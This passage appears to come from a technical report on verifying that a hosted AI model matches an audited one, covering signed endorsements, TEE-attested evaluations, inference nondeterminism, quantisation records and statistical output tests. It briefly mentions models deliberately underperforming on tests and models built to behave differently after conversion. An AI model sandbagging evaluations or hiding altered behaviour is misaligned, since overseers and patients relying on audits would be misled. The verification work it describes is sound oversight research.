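CoRIM's conditional endorsement can carry this statement. One for Triage-1 could look like this in simplified form. The test and its result are invented.

```
Signed by: Example Audit Ltd

if the evidence shows:
  model files      the six approved digests
  system-prompt    sha-256 cd0aa985...
  temperature      0.0
  engine           an approved digest, weights at 16 bits
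then add:
  test             urgency-cases, version 3
  test-digest      sha-256 aaa94026...
  cases            2000
  under-triage     1.2%
  tested-on        20 February 2026
```

Under-triage here is the share of urgent patients whom the model rated as less urgent. If the conditions hold, the verifier adds the five test claims under the auditor's key and copies them into the attestation result, in EAR's field for facts that the verifier supplied. The hospital's software then reads both the verdict on the model and the claims about it. Its policy could require under-triage of at most 2% on a test less than a year old. A certificate or a regulator's approval would work the same way, with different claims. Neither CoRIM nor EAR has standard fields for test scores, so a profile would have to define their names and units.

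The hospital doesn't need the weights for any of this. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that, for software in general, checking an attestation takes only the hash of the code, so an audit tied to that hash also covers every attested output of the code. A developer could therefore show its model to an auditor, keep it secret from everyone else, and still let customers check that the audit applies.

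### Bound and unbound claims

The auditor would have been wrong to shorten the endorsement by listing only the weight files as conditions. Three definitions from Ristea and Mavroudis help show why.

- **Resolution** is a mapping r: I → S ∪ {⊥} from identifiers to system configurations. S holds the configurations relevant to the kind of claim in question, and ⊥ means that the identifier leads to nothing.
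- **Referential stability** holds for an identifier i over a context C if r(i; c) is the same for every observation c in C. The context can be a period, a jurisdiction, a group of users or a combination of these. The notation is stable(r, i, C).
- **A bound claim** is a claim about the system that i identifies, for use in context C, where stable(r, i, C) holds and r(i) ≠ ⊥. Any other claim is unbound.

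The last definition needs its second condition because an identifier that always leads to nothing counts as stable.

A claim that is not tied to an identified model may still be true. Ristea and Mavroudis split a safety claim into a substantive part, that some configuration passed a test, and a referential part, that later users of the same identifier reach that configuration. If the referential part fails, nobody can tell which system was tested, however good the test was.

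Suppose the auditor approved Triage-1 in March and Provider A added a line to the system prompt in June.

| Identifier | Configuration in March | Configuration in June | Auditor's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name "Triage-1" | Approved | Changed | Unbound |
| Digests of the four weight files | Approved | Changed | Unbound |
| The complete manifest | Approved | Approved | Bound |

The weight digests still match in June, so if the endorsement listed only those, the verifier would keep applying the March test result to the changed service. The complete manifest still ties the result to the March configuration, which Provider A no longer serves, so the verifier can see that the result doesn't cover the live service.

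Ristea and Mavroudis call this use of identifiers the audit-validity workflow. An auditor certifies a system at time t₀, often before its public release. At t₁ someone asks whether the deployed system is the certified one. If it isn't, it needs a new certificate. A name alone can't settle the question, so an auditor who has no other identifier must either repeat the audit on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has changed, or treat every interaction as possibly uncertified. Attestation lets the hospital check the system with each request, but only if the provider cooperates. According to Ristea and Mavroudis's survey, the configuration labels that OpenAI returned with its answers were too unstable to use instead.

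Taken strictly, the definition of stability would make almost every claim unbound within weeks, since each new GPU driver produces a new configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis soften it by limiting S to relevant configurations and by calling a resolution unstable when it leads to "materially different" ones, but they don't explain how to judge what is material. The auditor is probably best placed to decide whether a corrected spelling mistake in the prompt matters. It can rerun the test with the new prompt and sign a second endorsement for the new digest.

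The same issue arises when someone complains about an answer the model has already given. Duddu and He propose a signed record that ties each output to the model, the input and the system prompt. With these records, an investigator could tell which of June's answers came before the edit and which came after, and therefore which ones the March test covers.

### Running the test inside a TEE

So far the hospital has only the auditor's word that it tested the files whose digests it signed. The auditor could have mixed up two versions. If the developer keeps its weights private and gives the auditor access only through an API, the auditor can't compute the digests. Running the test inside a TEE deals with both problems, because the hardware attests to the software that measured the model and produced the score. An early version, *Laminator* (2024), tied a model to its accuracy on a test set in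 this way, but only for classifiers running on a CPU.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, extended the idea to language models and to the customer's later use of them. Their protocol has three stages:

1. **Preparation**, which is optional. A TEE quantises the model and signs a statement linking the digest of the original to the digest of the copy.
2. **Audit.** The developer and the auditor each check the TEE's software and then send it the encrypted model and the encrypted test. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither the model's code nor the test's code can falsify the measurements. It signs a statement that ties the digests of the model, the test code and the test data to the score, and publishes it in a transparency log.
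3. **Use.** Another TEE loads the model and stops if the digest differs from the audited one. It signs each answer together with the user's prompt, the model's digest and the score.

The system hides the test questions from the developer and the weights from the auditor. The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no GPU, so Schnabl and colleagues used a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, quantised to 4 bits. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared the enclave with ordinary processors. The accuracy column shows results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the last column shows how often the model produced toxic text.

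| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy | Toxic outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 CPU cores, 4-bit model | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 CPU cores, 4-bit model | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 CPU cores, 4-bit model | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| GPU, 16-bit model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

At these prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for a CPU without an enclave. A test of 2,000 cases with 200-token answers would take about 60 hours in the enclave, compared with 33 minutes on the GPU. Most of the difference comes from using a CPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of perhaps five times on GPUs that support confidential computing.

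The accuracy figures also show that a score alone establishes little. The first three rows come from the same 4-bit model, but their results differ by up to four percentage points. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the small differences to random sampling. With 500 questions, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so chance alone would produce roughly this spread. An endorsement should therefore state the number of test cases, as the one for Triage-1 does.

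Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could have the quantised copy audited and deploy the full model, using the signed link from the optional first stage to show that the audit is a valid approximation. The link shows where the copy came from, but not that it behaves like the full model. In this experiment, the 4-bit model scored about 6 to 10 points below the 16-bit one, though the context size also differed.

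Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, removed most of the cost by running the evaluation on an NVIDIA H100 GPU attached to an Intel TDX virtual machine. What they call a proof of evaluation contains

h(model), h(tokenizer), h(test set), h(score), GPU evidence,

where h is a hash function. The hardware signs these values along with the measurement of the software that ran the test. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, the whole run took 7.93 minutes instead of 7.73. Across three models, the added time was between 0.9% and 2.5% when the test set fitted in protected memory. It rose to between 7.7% and 11.2% when the test set stayed on disk, because the host could alter a question there at any moment and the software had to hash each one as it read it. These percentages use the same TDX machine as their baseline, so they leave out the cost of the TEE itself.

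The proof has no entry for a system prompt or sampling settings. For Triage-1, the evaluators would have to add them or build them into the measured software. Otherwise the proof would tie the score only to the weights and tokenizer, and the hospital would again face the problem of the June prompt. Chantasantitam and colleagues also assume that the weights fit in one GPU's memory, which Triage-1's do not. Newer hardware eases this limitation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that encrypts the direct links between GPUs as well as the link to the CPU.

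*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., November 2026) describes a test of a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The evaluation institute AVERI supplied prompts that no model had ever processed, from the private reserve of the safety benchmark AILuminate. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second private test for harmful content in a local context. Both sides' material went into a TEE with an H100, where code was to run only after both had approved it.

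The pilot shows that two organisations will put real secrets into such an arrangement, but it gives weaker assurance than the design. Google's inference software contained proprietary parts that AVERI couldn't inspect, and AVERI accepted this. Outsiders can't reproduce the builds of the operating system, and Google's own services sign and verify the attestation report. Trask and colleagues don't publish scores. They also don't describe a check that the model in the enclave was the one Google serves to customers, and the hospital would need that link. They found that legal agreements and code review now limit such evaluations more than computing cost does.

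### Authority for weak tests

Attestation could make a poor test look better than it is. A score backed by a chip manufacturer's signature seems scientific, so a hospital manager may not ask whether the 2,000 cases included any children. The developer could also choose an easy test and still get a valid attestation.

The usual reply is that attestation identifies only what was tested. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* acknowledges this limit in its own design, which signs a record linking each application, the model, the rubric and the resulting score. The record shows that the declared model and rubric processed the application, but the quality of the judgement is left to bias analyses and human reviewers. Identifying the test can still help when the test is weak. If critics later show that version 3 of the urgency cases is flawed, every endorsement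 that cites its digest becomes suspect, and the hospital can search for those endorsements.

But the reply is incomplete, because a digest of a secret test doesn't let anyone judge the test's quality. Someone the hospital trusts has to have read the questions. Publishing them creates a different weakness, since they can end up in training data, and a model that has memorised the answers will earn a genuine, correctly signed score that is worthless as evidence of its ability. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong signs of such leakage for about half of 31 models.

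Developers can also choose to publish only their best results. Trask and colleagues mention a laboratory that tried 27 private variants on a public leaderboard and published only the best. Attesting that variant's score wouldn't reveal the other 26. The protocol by Schnabl and colleagues partly addresses this by having the TEE publish one statement when it starts and another with the score. A start statement with no matching score would at least give people a reason to ask what happened, provided that someone watches the log and the host can't also block the first statement.

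Signatures don't help when a model underperforms on purpose or an evaluator fails to draw out what it can do. Those problems require better testing methods. The practical danger is that people will misread the result, so an attestation result should name the test and give the score, and leave judgments such as "safe" to people who have read both.

### One model from training to deployment

Governments checking each other's AI systems would have much less trust in each other than the hospital has in its auditor, and they might also want to know that the model under test came from a declared training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how one country could prove this to another.

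In Scher and Thiergart's main proposal, a trusted execution environment (TEE) hashes the weights and the inference code during evaluation and signs the result. Inspectors compare this hash with the one from deployment. To link the deployed model to its training, a verifier reruns parts of the training run and compares the digest of the final weights with that of the deployed weights. They rate the feasibility of the whole chain as medium, with one to four years of development. They regard the problem as solved in principle and the technology as close to ready for production. However, they doubt the hardware because nobody has tested current AI chips enough to trust them against a well-resourced state with physical access to them. If the chips have flaws that nobody can repair, even these basic guarantees could take several years.

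Two years into that range, the prototypes cover evaluation and use. Chantasantitam and colleagues also produced attested records of training for GPT-2, a very small model by current standards. The doubt about states remains. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways of governing AI systems in use and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

Scher and Thiergart also discuss a looser proof, which would show that the released model derives from the tested one with only a few modifications. Developers often change a model between outside testing and release, so an exact match would fail even without deception. A tamper-proof record of each change could provide this proof, and an agreement could then limit how much a model may change after its evaluation. Where the technology isn't good enough, inspectors could watch the evaluation, or both sides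 could use a data centre they trust.

### What the law requires about versions

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers developers of the models trained with the most computing power. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) says the report must include the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use, but it doesn't list a digest. The developer may redact trade secrets but must keep the unredacted information for five years.

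Ristea and Mavroudis overstate the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) when they describe it as requiring developers to disclose and justify any "substantial modification". Developers must publish justifications for material changes to their safety frameworks, as the National Law Review explains, while a modified model requires a new report. The phrase they quote appears in the bill in a summary of an older law on training data.

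The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* summarises what the documentation must cover, including the model's tasks, architecture, parameters, input and output formats, distribution and licence. Two versions of a model with different weights could share all of these details. Providers can meet the duty by signing the transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which supplies a standard documentation form. Under the code's separate safety commitments, signatories submit a Safety and Security Model Report before release and update it as risks change, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

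Both regimes therefore attach duties to versions and changes, but the contents these law firms list would not let an outsider match a document to a running system. The gap would be wider for Triage-1, because SB 53 places its duty on the developer, while the June change was a host's edit to a system prompt. A regulator who wanted each document to stay tied to a specific model could ask for it to include the digest of a manifest. The digest adds 32 bytes and reveals nothing about the weights, so a developer would have little reason to redact it.

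## Deciding whether two deployments with different digests run the same model

Provider B's 8-bit copy of Triage-1 matches none of the auditor's weight digests, so the verifier rejects it. The verifier would also reject the approved weights if somebody had merely saved them as eight files instead of four. The digests alone don't show which mismatch should worry the hospital. The answer depends on what the hospital means by "the same model".

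### Five meanings of "same model"

| Meaning | What can prove it | Who must cooperate | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical files | File digests from a measured loader | The provider, and whoever publishes the digests | Detecting tampering and substitution |
| Identical tensors | Tensor digests, computed by agreed rules for canonical serialisation | The same parties, who must also agree on the rules | Hosts that repackage files |
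| Approved derivation from the same source | A signed record of the conversion, or a repeat of it | Whoever converted the weights, and an auditor who accepts the method | Licences, and agreements that limit changes to a model |
| Same computation within a tolerance | Recomputing some of the work and comparing the numbers | A verifier with the weights, and a provider that discloses its settings | Checking that a provider runs what it declares |
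| Same behaviour on a test | Running one test on both deployments | Someone with access to both and a good test | Applying an auditor's findings to another copy |

Identical files contain identical tensors, but the computation can still differ if a provider rounds the tensors after loading them. Deployments that run the same computation can also provide different services if their system prompts differ. Matching test scores don't prove that two deployments run the same model, because unrelated models could get the same score.

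Another weakness of comparing weights within a tolerance is that small differences can add up over successive copies. If three successive conversions each move a weight by 0.004 in the same direction and the tolerance is 0.005, every copy is within tolerance of the one before it, but the last differs from the original by 0.012. A verifier should therefore compare each copy with the approved original.

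Provider B's copy differs from the original in both its files and its tensors. It probably derives from the approved weights, but the hospital has no proof of that yet, and nobody has compared its computation or advice with the original's.

### Changes between the approved files and the running model

Tsyrulnikov distinguishes the stored files, which a digest identifies, from the model as the server executes it. Some common changes affect only the files or only the executed model.

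| Change | File digests | Weight values | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converting to another file format | Change | Same, if the new format can hold every value | None from the conversion itself |
| Dividing the weights among more files | Change | Same | None |
| Dividing the work among more GPUs | Same | Same | Small rounding differences |
| Quantisation before loading | Change | Change | Varies with the method and precision |
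| Quantisation after loading | Same | Change in memory | Varies with the method and precision |
| Merging an adapter into the weights | Change | Change | Small rounding differences from running the adapter separately |
| Fused kernels | Same | Same | Small rounding differences |
| Speculative decoding | Same, plus a second model | Same | Usually small rounding differences |

An engine can run an adapter alongside the original weights or merge it into them in advance. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but merging rounds each new weight. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. If an adapter adds 0.003 to a weight of 1, the merged weight rounds back to 1 and the change is lost, whereas an engine that runs the adapter separately retains it.

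A kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU. Ordinary kernels often round their results to 16 bits before passing them on. A fused kernel combines several steps and can keep more bits in the results between them.

In speculative decoding, a small model proposes the next few tokens (units of text), and the main model checks them all in one pass. At a temperature of 0, the main model accepts only the tokens it would have chosen itself, so the small model should affect only the speed. But checking several tokens at once uses different kernels from producing them one at a time, which can change the rounding.

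### Why the same weights can give different answers

Between 1 and 2, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 1/128, or about 0.0078. Consider adding 1, 0.5, 0.0016 and 0.0027, whose exact sum is 1.5043. The result depends on the order:

- **One number at a time:** 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Adding 0.0016 gives 1.5016, which rounds back to 1.5. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.5027, which also rounds back to 1.5.
- **In pairs:** 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and 0.0016 + 0.0027 = 0.0043. Their sum is 1.5043, which rounds up to 1.5078.

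Both orders are valid, and a GPU may use either. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the choice can depend on the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. With one request, a kernel may split each sum between two processing units to keep both busy, and so add in pairs. With four requests, it can give each unit whole sums and add one number at a time.

The hospital could send the same message twice to an honest Provider A, at a temperature of 0, and get two different answers, because the batch size can affect the answer and changes with the number of other customers at that moment. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that a common explanation, that a GPU's parallel units finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong, since running the same batch again normally gives exactly the same bits.

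A tiny difference changes the text only when two candidate tokens have almost equal scores. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one run scored "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%, while another scored "have" at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next, so the rest of the two answers can differ widely.

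### How often answers change

Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 in 12 configurations that combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. Each model's weights and the prompts stayed the same. In bfloat16, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations, and the standard deviation of its answer length was about 9,000 tokens. The accuracy of the two models that didn't write out long chains of reasoning varied by less than 2 points on the same questions. With 32-bit arithmetic, accuracy on this test barely varied for any of the four models.

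In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) changed only the batch size, from 1 to 32, on a much smaller model. In float16, a 16-bit format, this changed 62 of 32,640 next-token choices (0.19%). In all 62 cases, the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. In a separate comparison of formats, they found 320 changes in bfloat16, 45 in float16 and none in float32.

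Small rates of change per token add up over a whole answer. If each token has an independent 1% chance of changing, a 100-token answer has a 63% chance of changing somewhere. On grade-school mathematics questions, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of answers differed between the two batch sizes. Extra training that widened the gaps between leading scores cut this to 38.1%, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The training also changes the weights, so the auditor would have to approve the result as a new model.

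A single trial can miss the effect of batch size. In one sweep, batch size made no difference for inputs of 512 tokens, but batches of 8 or 16 changed more than half of the score gaps for inputs of 384 tokens.

Some output differences that look numerical have other causes. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that one model's chat template inserts the current date into the prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts gave different outputs on different GPUs for that reason alone. The template's digest would have matched on both days. If Triage-1's template did this, the auditor would need a reference value for the date setting too.

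### Deterministic inference and its cost

If a server always produced the same bits for the same request, a verifier with the weights could repeat the request and look for an exact match. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines this property formally. For a fixed model and configuration, two requests with the same prompt and initial sampling state must produce bit-identical scores at every position that both runs reach, whatever else the server is doing.

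Engineers have tried several ways to make inference deterministic. Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order for every batch size. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different answers with ordinary kernels and one with the new kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding such kernels to a popular inference engine. Zhao and colleagues keep the ordinary kernels but process each prompt alone and then pad every batch to one fixed size. Qin and colleagues built an engine and proved mathematically that scheduling and memory reuse can't change its scores. *EigenAI* (2026) combines deterministic kernels with a fixed software stack.

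| Method | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| First batch-invariant kernels, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* | 42 seconds for a task that took 26 |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, from LMSYS | 34% slower on average |
| Batch-invariant kernels, as measured by Zhao and colleagues | Up to 74% fewer tokens per second |
| Fixed batch size, from Zhao and colleagues | 15% to 324% faster than batch-invariant kernels |
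| Verified engine, from Qin and colleagues | 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes at generating text, but slower than ordinary vLLM |
| Fixed kernels and software, in *EigenAI* | About 1.8% more delay |

These figures come from different models, GPUs and workloads, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Determinism can also slow down other customers' requests. In *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed determinism forced a batch of 11 through slower kernels, which cut the batch's throughput by 56%.

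A server's "deterministic" setting may not cover everything the server does. Qin and colleagues tested deterministic settings in two widely used engines. Most configurations matched every time on one of Meta's Llama models, but all had mismatches on one of Google's Gemma models. In one configuration, only 5 of 384 comparisons matched when the engine read a text all at once instead of generating it token by token.

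Most guarantees also hold only for one type of GPU. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee excludes other hardware, kernel versions, number formats and ways of dividing the work, and *BlockLock* (2026) treats each GPU architecture as a separate deployment. Cooper and colleagues, however, got bit-identical results on three generations of NVIDIA GPU for a model's linear layers, which do most of the computation, by fixing the order of every addition in those layers. Their software ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as the 32-bit method that Yuan and colleagues proposed.

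*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) avoids special kernels. With ordinary software, outputs were bit-identical once the GPU model, software versions, number format, division of work and batch size were fixed. The exceptions were a few kernels for integer weights, which add numbers in an unpredictable order. Provider A could therefore run at full speed and record the batch size, which adds one integer to the record each time the model runs. The contents of the other requests in the batch never affected the result, so a verifier wouldn't need other patients' messages to repeat a computation. It might not need the same GPU either, because Cankaya also reproduced several NVIDIA GPUs' results bit for bit in software on a CPU.

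None of these methods identifies a model on its own. Provider B could serve its 8-bit copy deterministically, so an exact match is informative only if the verifier recomputes the answer from weights it already knows.

### Choosing a tolerance

A verifier that can't reproduce every bit has to decide how much difference to allow. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes repeating parts of a computation inside a TEE and comparing the relative error with a threshold τ:

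‖x − y‖ / ‖y‖ < τ

Here y is the verifier's list of numbers, x is the provider's, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a list's squared entries. If y is (3, 4) and x is (3.01, 4), the relative error is 0.01 / 5 = 0.002. The threshold depends on the number format, since 16-bit arithmetic has larger rounding errors than 32-bit.

The same paper's approach needs one threshold for a whole block of work, whereas *TAO* (2025) sets two limits for each operation. One is the largest rounding error that floating-point rules permit. The other is tighter and comes from measurements of the particular model.

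Any fixed threshold involves a tradeoff, as *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) explains for training. A strict threshold rejects honest runs when a rare step has an unusually large error. A loose one lets a cheater introduce small deviations at every step, which can accumulate until they change the model. This danger is greater in training, where each step starts from the weights the last one produced. In *TAO*'s tests, the permitted deviations did not naturally compound.

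Whether Provider B passes depends partly on what it declares. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test of whether a provider followed a stated specification, which includes the weights, precision and sampling settings. Under such a test, serving an 8-bit copy is a violation if Provider B declared 16 bits, but not if it declared 8. Cankaya found that number format and precision caused larger differences than GPU type or batch size, so a well-chosen threshold could plausibly accept different GPUs and still catch an undeclared 8-bit copy.

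### The quantisation attestation in Sharif's draft

A provider that openly quantises a model could instead supply a record linking its copy to the original. Sharif defines such a record in the lifecycle draft of March 2026, which has expired and doesn't seem to have a later revision.

| Content of the record | What a verifier can do with it |
|---|---|
| Digest and signature of the source weights | Check that the conversion started from an approved model |
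| Digest of the quantised file | Match it with the file that the server loaded |
| Method, and the name and digest of the tool | Find the program that supposedly did the conversion |
| For each layer, digests before and after, the largest error and the mean squared error | Look for layers with unusual errors |
| Time, issuer and signature | Check who vouches for the record |

The source digest covers tensors and the quantised digest covers a file, so the auditor of Triage-1, who published only file digests, would have to publish a tensor digest too. The draft recommends that implementers set a maximum error for each quantisation method and reject models that exceed it, but suggests no values.

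The errors are easy to compute. Suppose the largest of a layer's four weights is 1.27. A simple 8-bit method divides each weight by 1.27/127 = 0.01 and stores the result, rounded to a whole number. To use a weight, the engine multiplies the stored number by 0.01.

| Original weight | Stored number | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.270 | 127 | 1.27 | 0 |
| −0.333 | −33 | −0.33 | 0.003 |
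| 0.052 | 5 | 0.05 | −0.002 |
| 0.004 | 0 | 0 | −0.004 |

The largest absolute error is 0.004. The mean squared error is (0 + 0.000009 + 0.000004 + 0.000016) / 4 = 0.00000725.

### Whether small errors mean similar behaviour

Small weight errors don't guarantee similar answers. Suppose each output of a layer is the sum of 10,000 weights, each multiplied by an input of 1 or −1, and quantisation moves every weight by exactly 0.004. If the errors have random signs, they mostly cancel, and an output typically changes by about 0.004 × √10,000 = 0.4. If they all push the output the same way, it changes by 0.004 × 10,000 = 40. In both cases, the record would show a largest weight error of 0.004 and a mean squared error of 0.000016.

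Large errors can also be harmless. If one weight matrix directly follows another, doubling every number in the first and halving every number in the second would normally leave the final result bit-for-bit identical, but the record would show large errors in both layers.

A small change in the scores can change the answer if two options were nearly tied. For Triage-1, this could affect patients on the border between "today" and "this week", where the hospital most needs consistent advice. The error figures don't show how many such patients there are. A developer could also deliberately build a model that behaves differently after conversion.

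The per-layer errors are still useful for finding accidents, such as a layer that the tool converted with the wrong scale. Anyone with both sets of weights can recompute the errors, so a verifier doesn't have to trust the issuer's figures.

### Three ways to approve Provider B's copy

The hospital could accept Sharif's record if it trusts whoever signed it. Checking this takes little work, but a tool's digest doesn't prove that the tool ran. If Provider B made the copy and signed the record itself, the hospital is relying almost entirely on Provider B's word until somebody recomputes the errors.

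Re-running the conversion gives stronger evidence. Triage-1's weights are public, so the auditor can download them, run the same tool and compare the digest of the result with that of Provider B's file. If the digests match, the auditor knows, without relying on Provider B, that the tool produces this file from the approved weights. Simple rounding handles each weight separately and should give the same result on any machine. Some methods run sample text through the model to decide how to round, so the auditor would need the same text and perhaps the same type of GPU. Sharif's record has no field for the sample text or the tool's detailed settings. If the weights were secret, the conversion could run in a TEE, as in the optional first stage of the protocol by Schnabl and colleagues.

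Neither method shows that the copy gives good advice. In Schnabl and colleagues' experiment, the 4-bit model was less accurate than the 16-bit one.

The third way is to list the 8-bit copy as a separate approved variant. The auditor runs the 2,000 urgency cases on it and signs a new manifest and a new endorsement with the copy's own result. The verifier still compares exact digests, so it needs no tolerance. The auditor should compare the two versions case by case as well as by overall score, because both could under-triage 1.2% of urgent patients but fail different patients.

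The drawback of separate approval is the amount of testing it requires. Spoczynski and Melara note that every fine-tuning, quantisation or adaptation requires new measurements and a new signature, and that a typical production system may have to verify dozens of variants a day. Triage-1 would probably need only a few variants, so separate approval is the best choice for the hospital. The auditor can re-run the conversion first to avoid testing a file of unknown origin. A company that produces dozens of variants daily may have to approve a conversion method and test only a sample of the resulting files.

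### Comparing servers with different TEEs

Once the auditor has approved the 8-bit copy, Provider B still has to prove that it loaded that copy. If its TEE comes from a different manufacturer than Provider A's, the hospital can't check this by comparing the two servers' registers.

The receipt format in Tsyrulnikov's draft makes this mistake easy, because it uses the same labels for Amazon's Nitro and Intel's TDX.

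| Label in the receipt | On Nitro | On TDX |
|---|---|---|
| pcr0 | The enclave's image | MRTD, the initial memory |
| pcr1 | The operating system's kernel and start-up files | RTMR0 |
| pcr2 | The application | RTMR1 |
| pcr3 | The server's role in Amazon's access system | RTMR2 |
| pcr4 | The identity of the server instance | RTMR3, where an application can record a model's digest |

A program that compared the two pcr4 values would be checking an Amazon server's identity against a record that may include Triage-1's digest. Every value is 48 bytes long, so a length check wouldn't catch the error. Before interpreting the registers, a verifier must read a separate field, measurement_type, to determine which column applies.

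Registers can differ even when both servers record the same model digest, because one additional entry in an RTMR changes its whole value.

The verifier should therefore appraise each server against reference values for that server's platform. It can then compare the model digests that the two measured loaders reported, if both loaders used the same hashing scheme. The digests for Providers A and B will still differ, and each should match the manifest for that provider's version of Triage-1.

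## Comparing deployments from their outputs and provider labels

Most hosted models come without attestation. Suppose Provider B runs its 8-bit copy of Triage-1 on ordinary servers, so the hospital receives only answers and whatever labels Provider B attaches to them. The hospital can still compare those answers with the approved model's. Because Triage-1's weights are public, the auditor can also repeat Provider B's computation.

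### Labels from the provider

One of the most detailed labels has been OpenAI's system_fingerprint, a short string that its API returned with each answer. In its documentation, OpenAI describes the string as identifying the configuration that served the request, and advises developers to treat a change in it as a sign that the system has changed.

Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the label stays the same when nothing changes on the customer's side. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected labels from 69,600 requests, 11,600 for each of six model names. Every request used the same prompt, a temperature of 0 and the same seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), and came from the same account and network address.

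| Model name | Share of requests with the commonest label | Different labels |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Model names that include a date are supposed to refer to a fixed version, but requests to even the most stable one returned 37 different labels. If an auditor had tied a finding about gpt-4.1 to its most common label, about 93% of requests would have returned a different label.

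In the survey, OpenAI's label for its serving configuration varied constantly under each name, but this doesn't show that the weights varied. OpenAI has never published exactly what the label covers, so a new label could reflect new software or a different type of server running the same weights. An unchanged label wouldn't prove that the weights had stayed the same either, because OpenAI decides when to change it.

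The labels were more useful for comparing names. The undated gpt-4o shared 121 labels with the August 2024 version, or 94% of that version's labels. This fits OpenAI's documentation, which said the undated name pointed to that version. The May and November 2024 versions shared no labels with any other name. OpenAI now marks the label field as deprecated, and its newer Responses API omits it.

### How an output test works

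An output test compares answers from the endpoint with reference answers from a model whose identity the tester trusts. It starts from the hypothesis that, for every prompt x in the test, both sources give each possible answer y with the same probability:

P(y | x) = Q(y | x).

The tester rejects this hypothesis if the two samples differ more than chance would plausibly explain. The test's false-alarm rate is how often it flags an honest endpoint, and the tester usually sets this rate in advance, often at 5%. The test's power is how often it flags an endpoint that differs.

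Suppose the auditor runs the approved files on its own machine and asks the model 100 times to pick red, blue or green at random. The auditor uses a temperature of 1 so that the answers vary. The hospital sends Provider B the same request 100 times with the same settings. The counts in this example are invented.

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's copy | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Provider B | 34 | 36 | 30 |
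| Expected in each row if the sources are the same | 42 | 33 | 25 |

The chi-squared statistic takes the squared difference between each observed and expected count, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results:

χ² = 2 × (8²/42 + 3²/33 + 5²/25) ≈ 5.59.

If the two sources were the same, chance would produce a value at least this large about 6.1% of the time, a probability called the p-value. Provider B therefore passes at a 5% false-alarm rate. With 200 answers from each source in the same proportions, the statistic would double to 11.19, the p-value would fall to 0.4%, and Provider B would fail. A pass on a small sample is therefore weak evidence that two models are the same.

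False alarms also accumulate over repeated tests. A hospital that ran a new test every week, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would expect two or three false alarms a year from an honest provider.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, built an audit from five prompts of this kind. They designed it for relays, which are services that pass requests on to other companies' models. The audit computes a p-value pⱼ for each prompt and combines the five:

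T = average of tan(π(½ − pⱼ)), overall p = ½ − arctan(T)/π.

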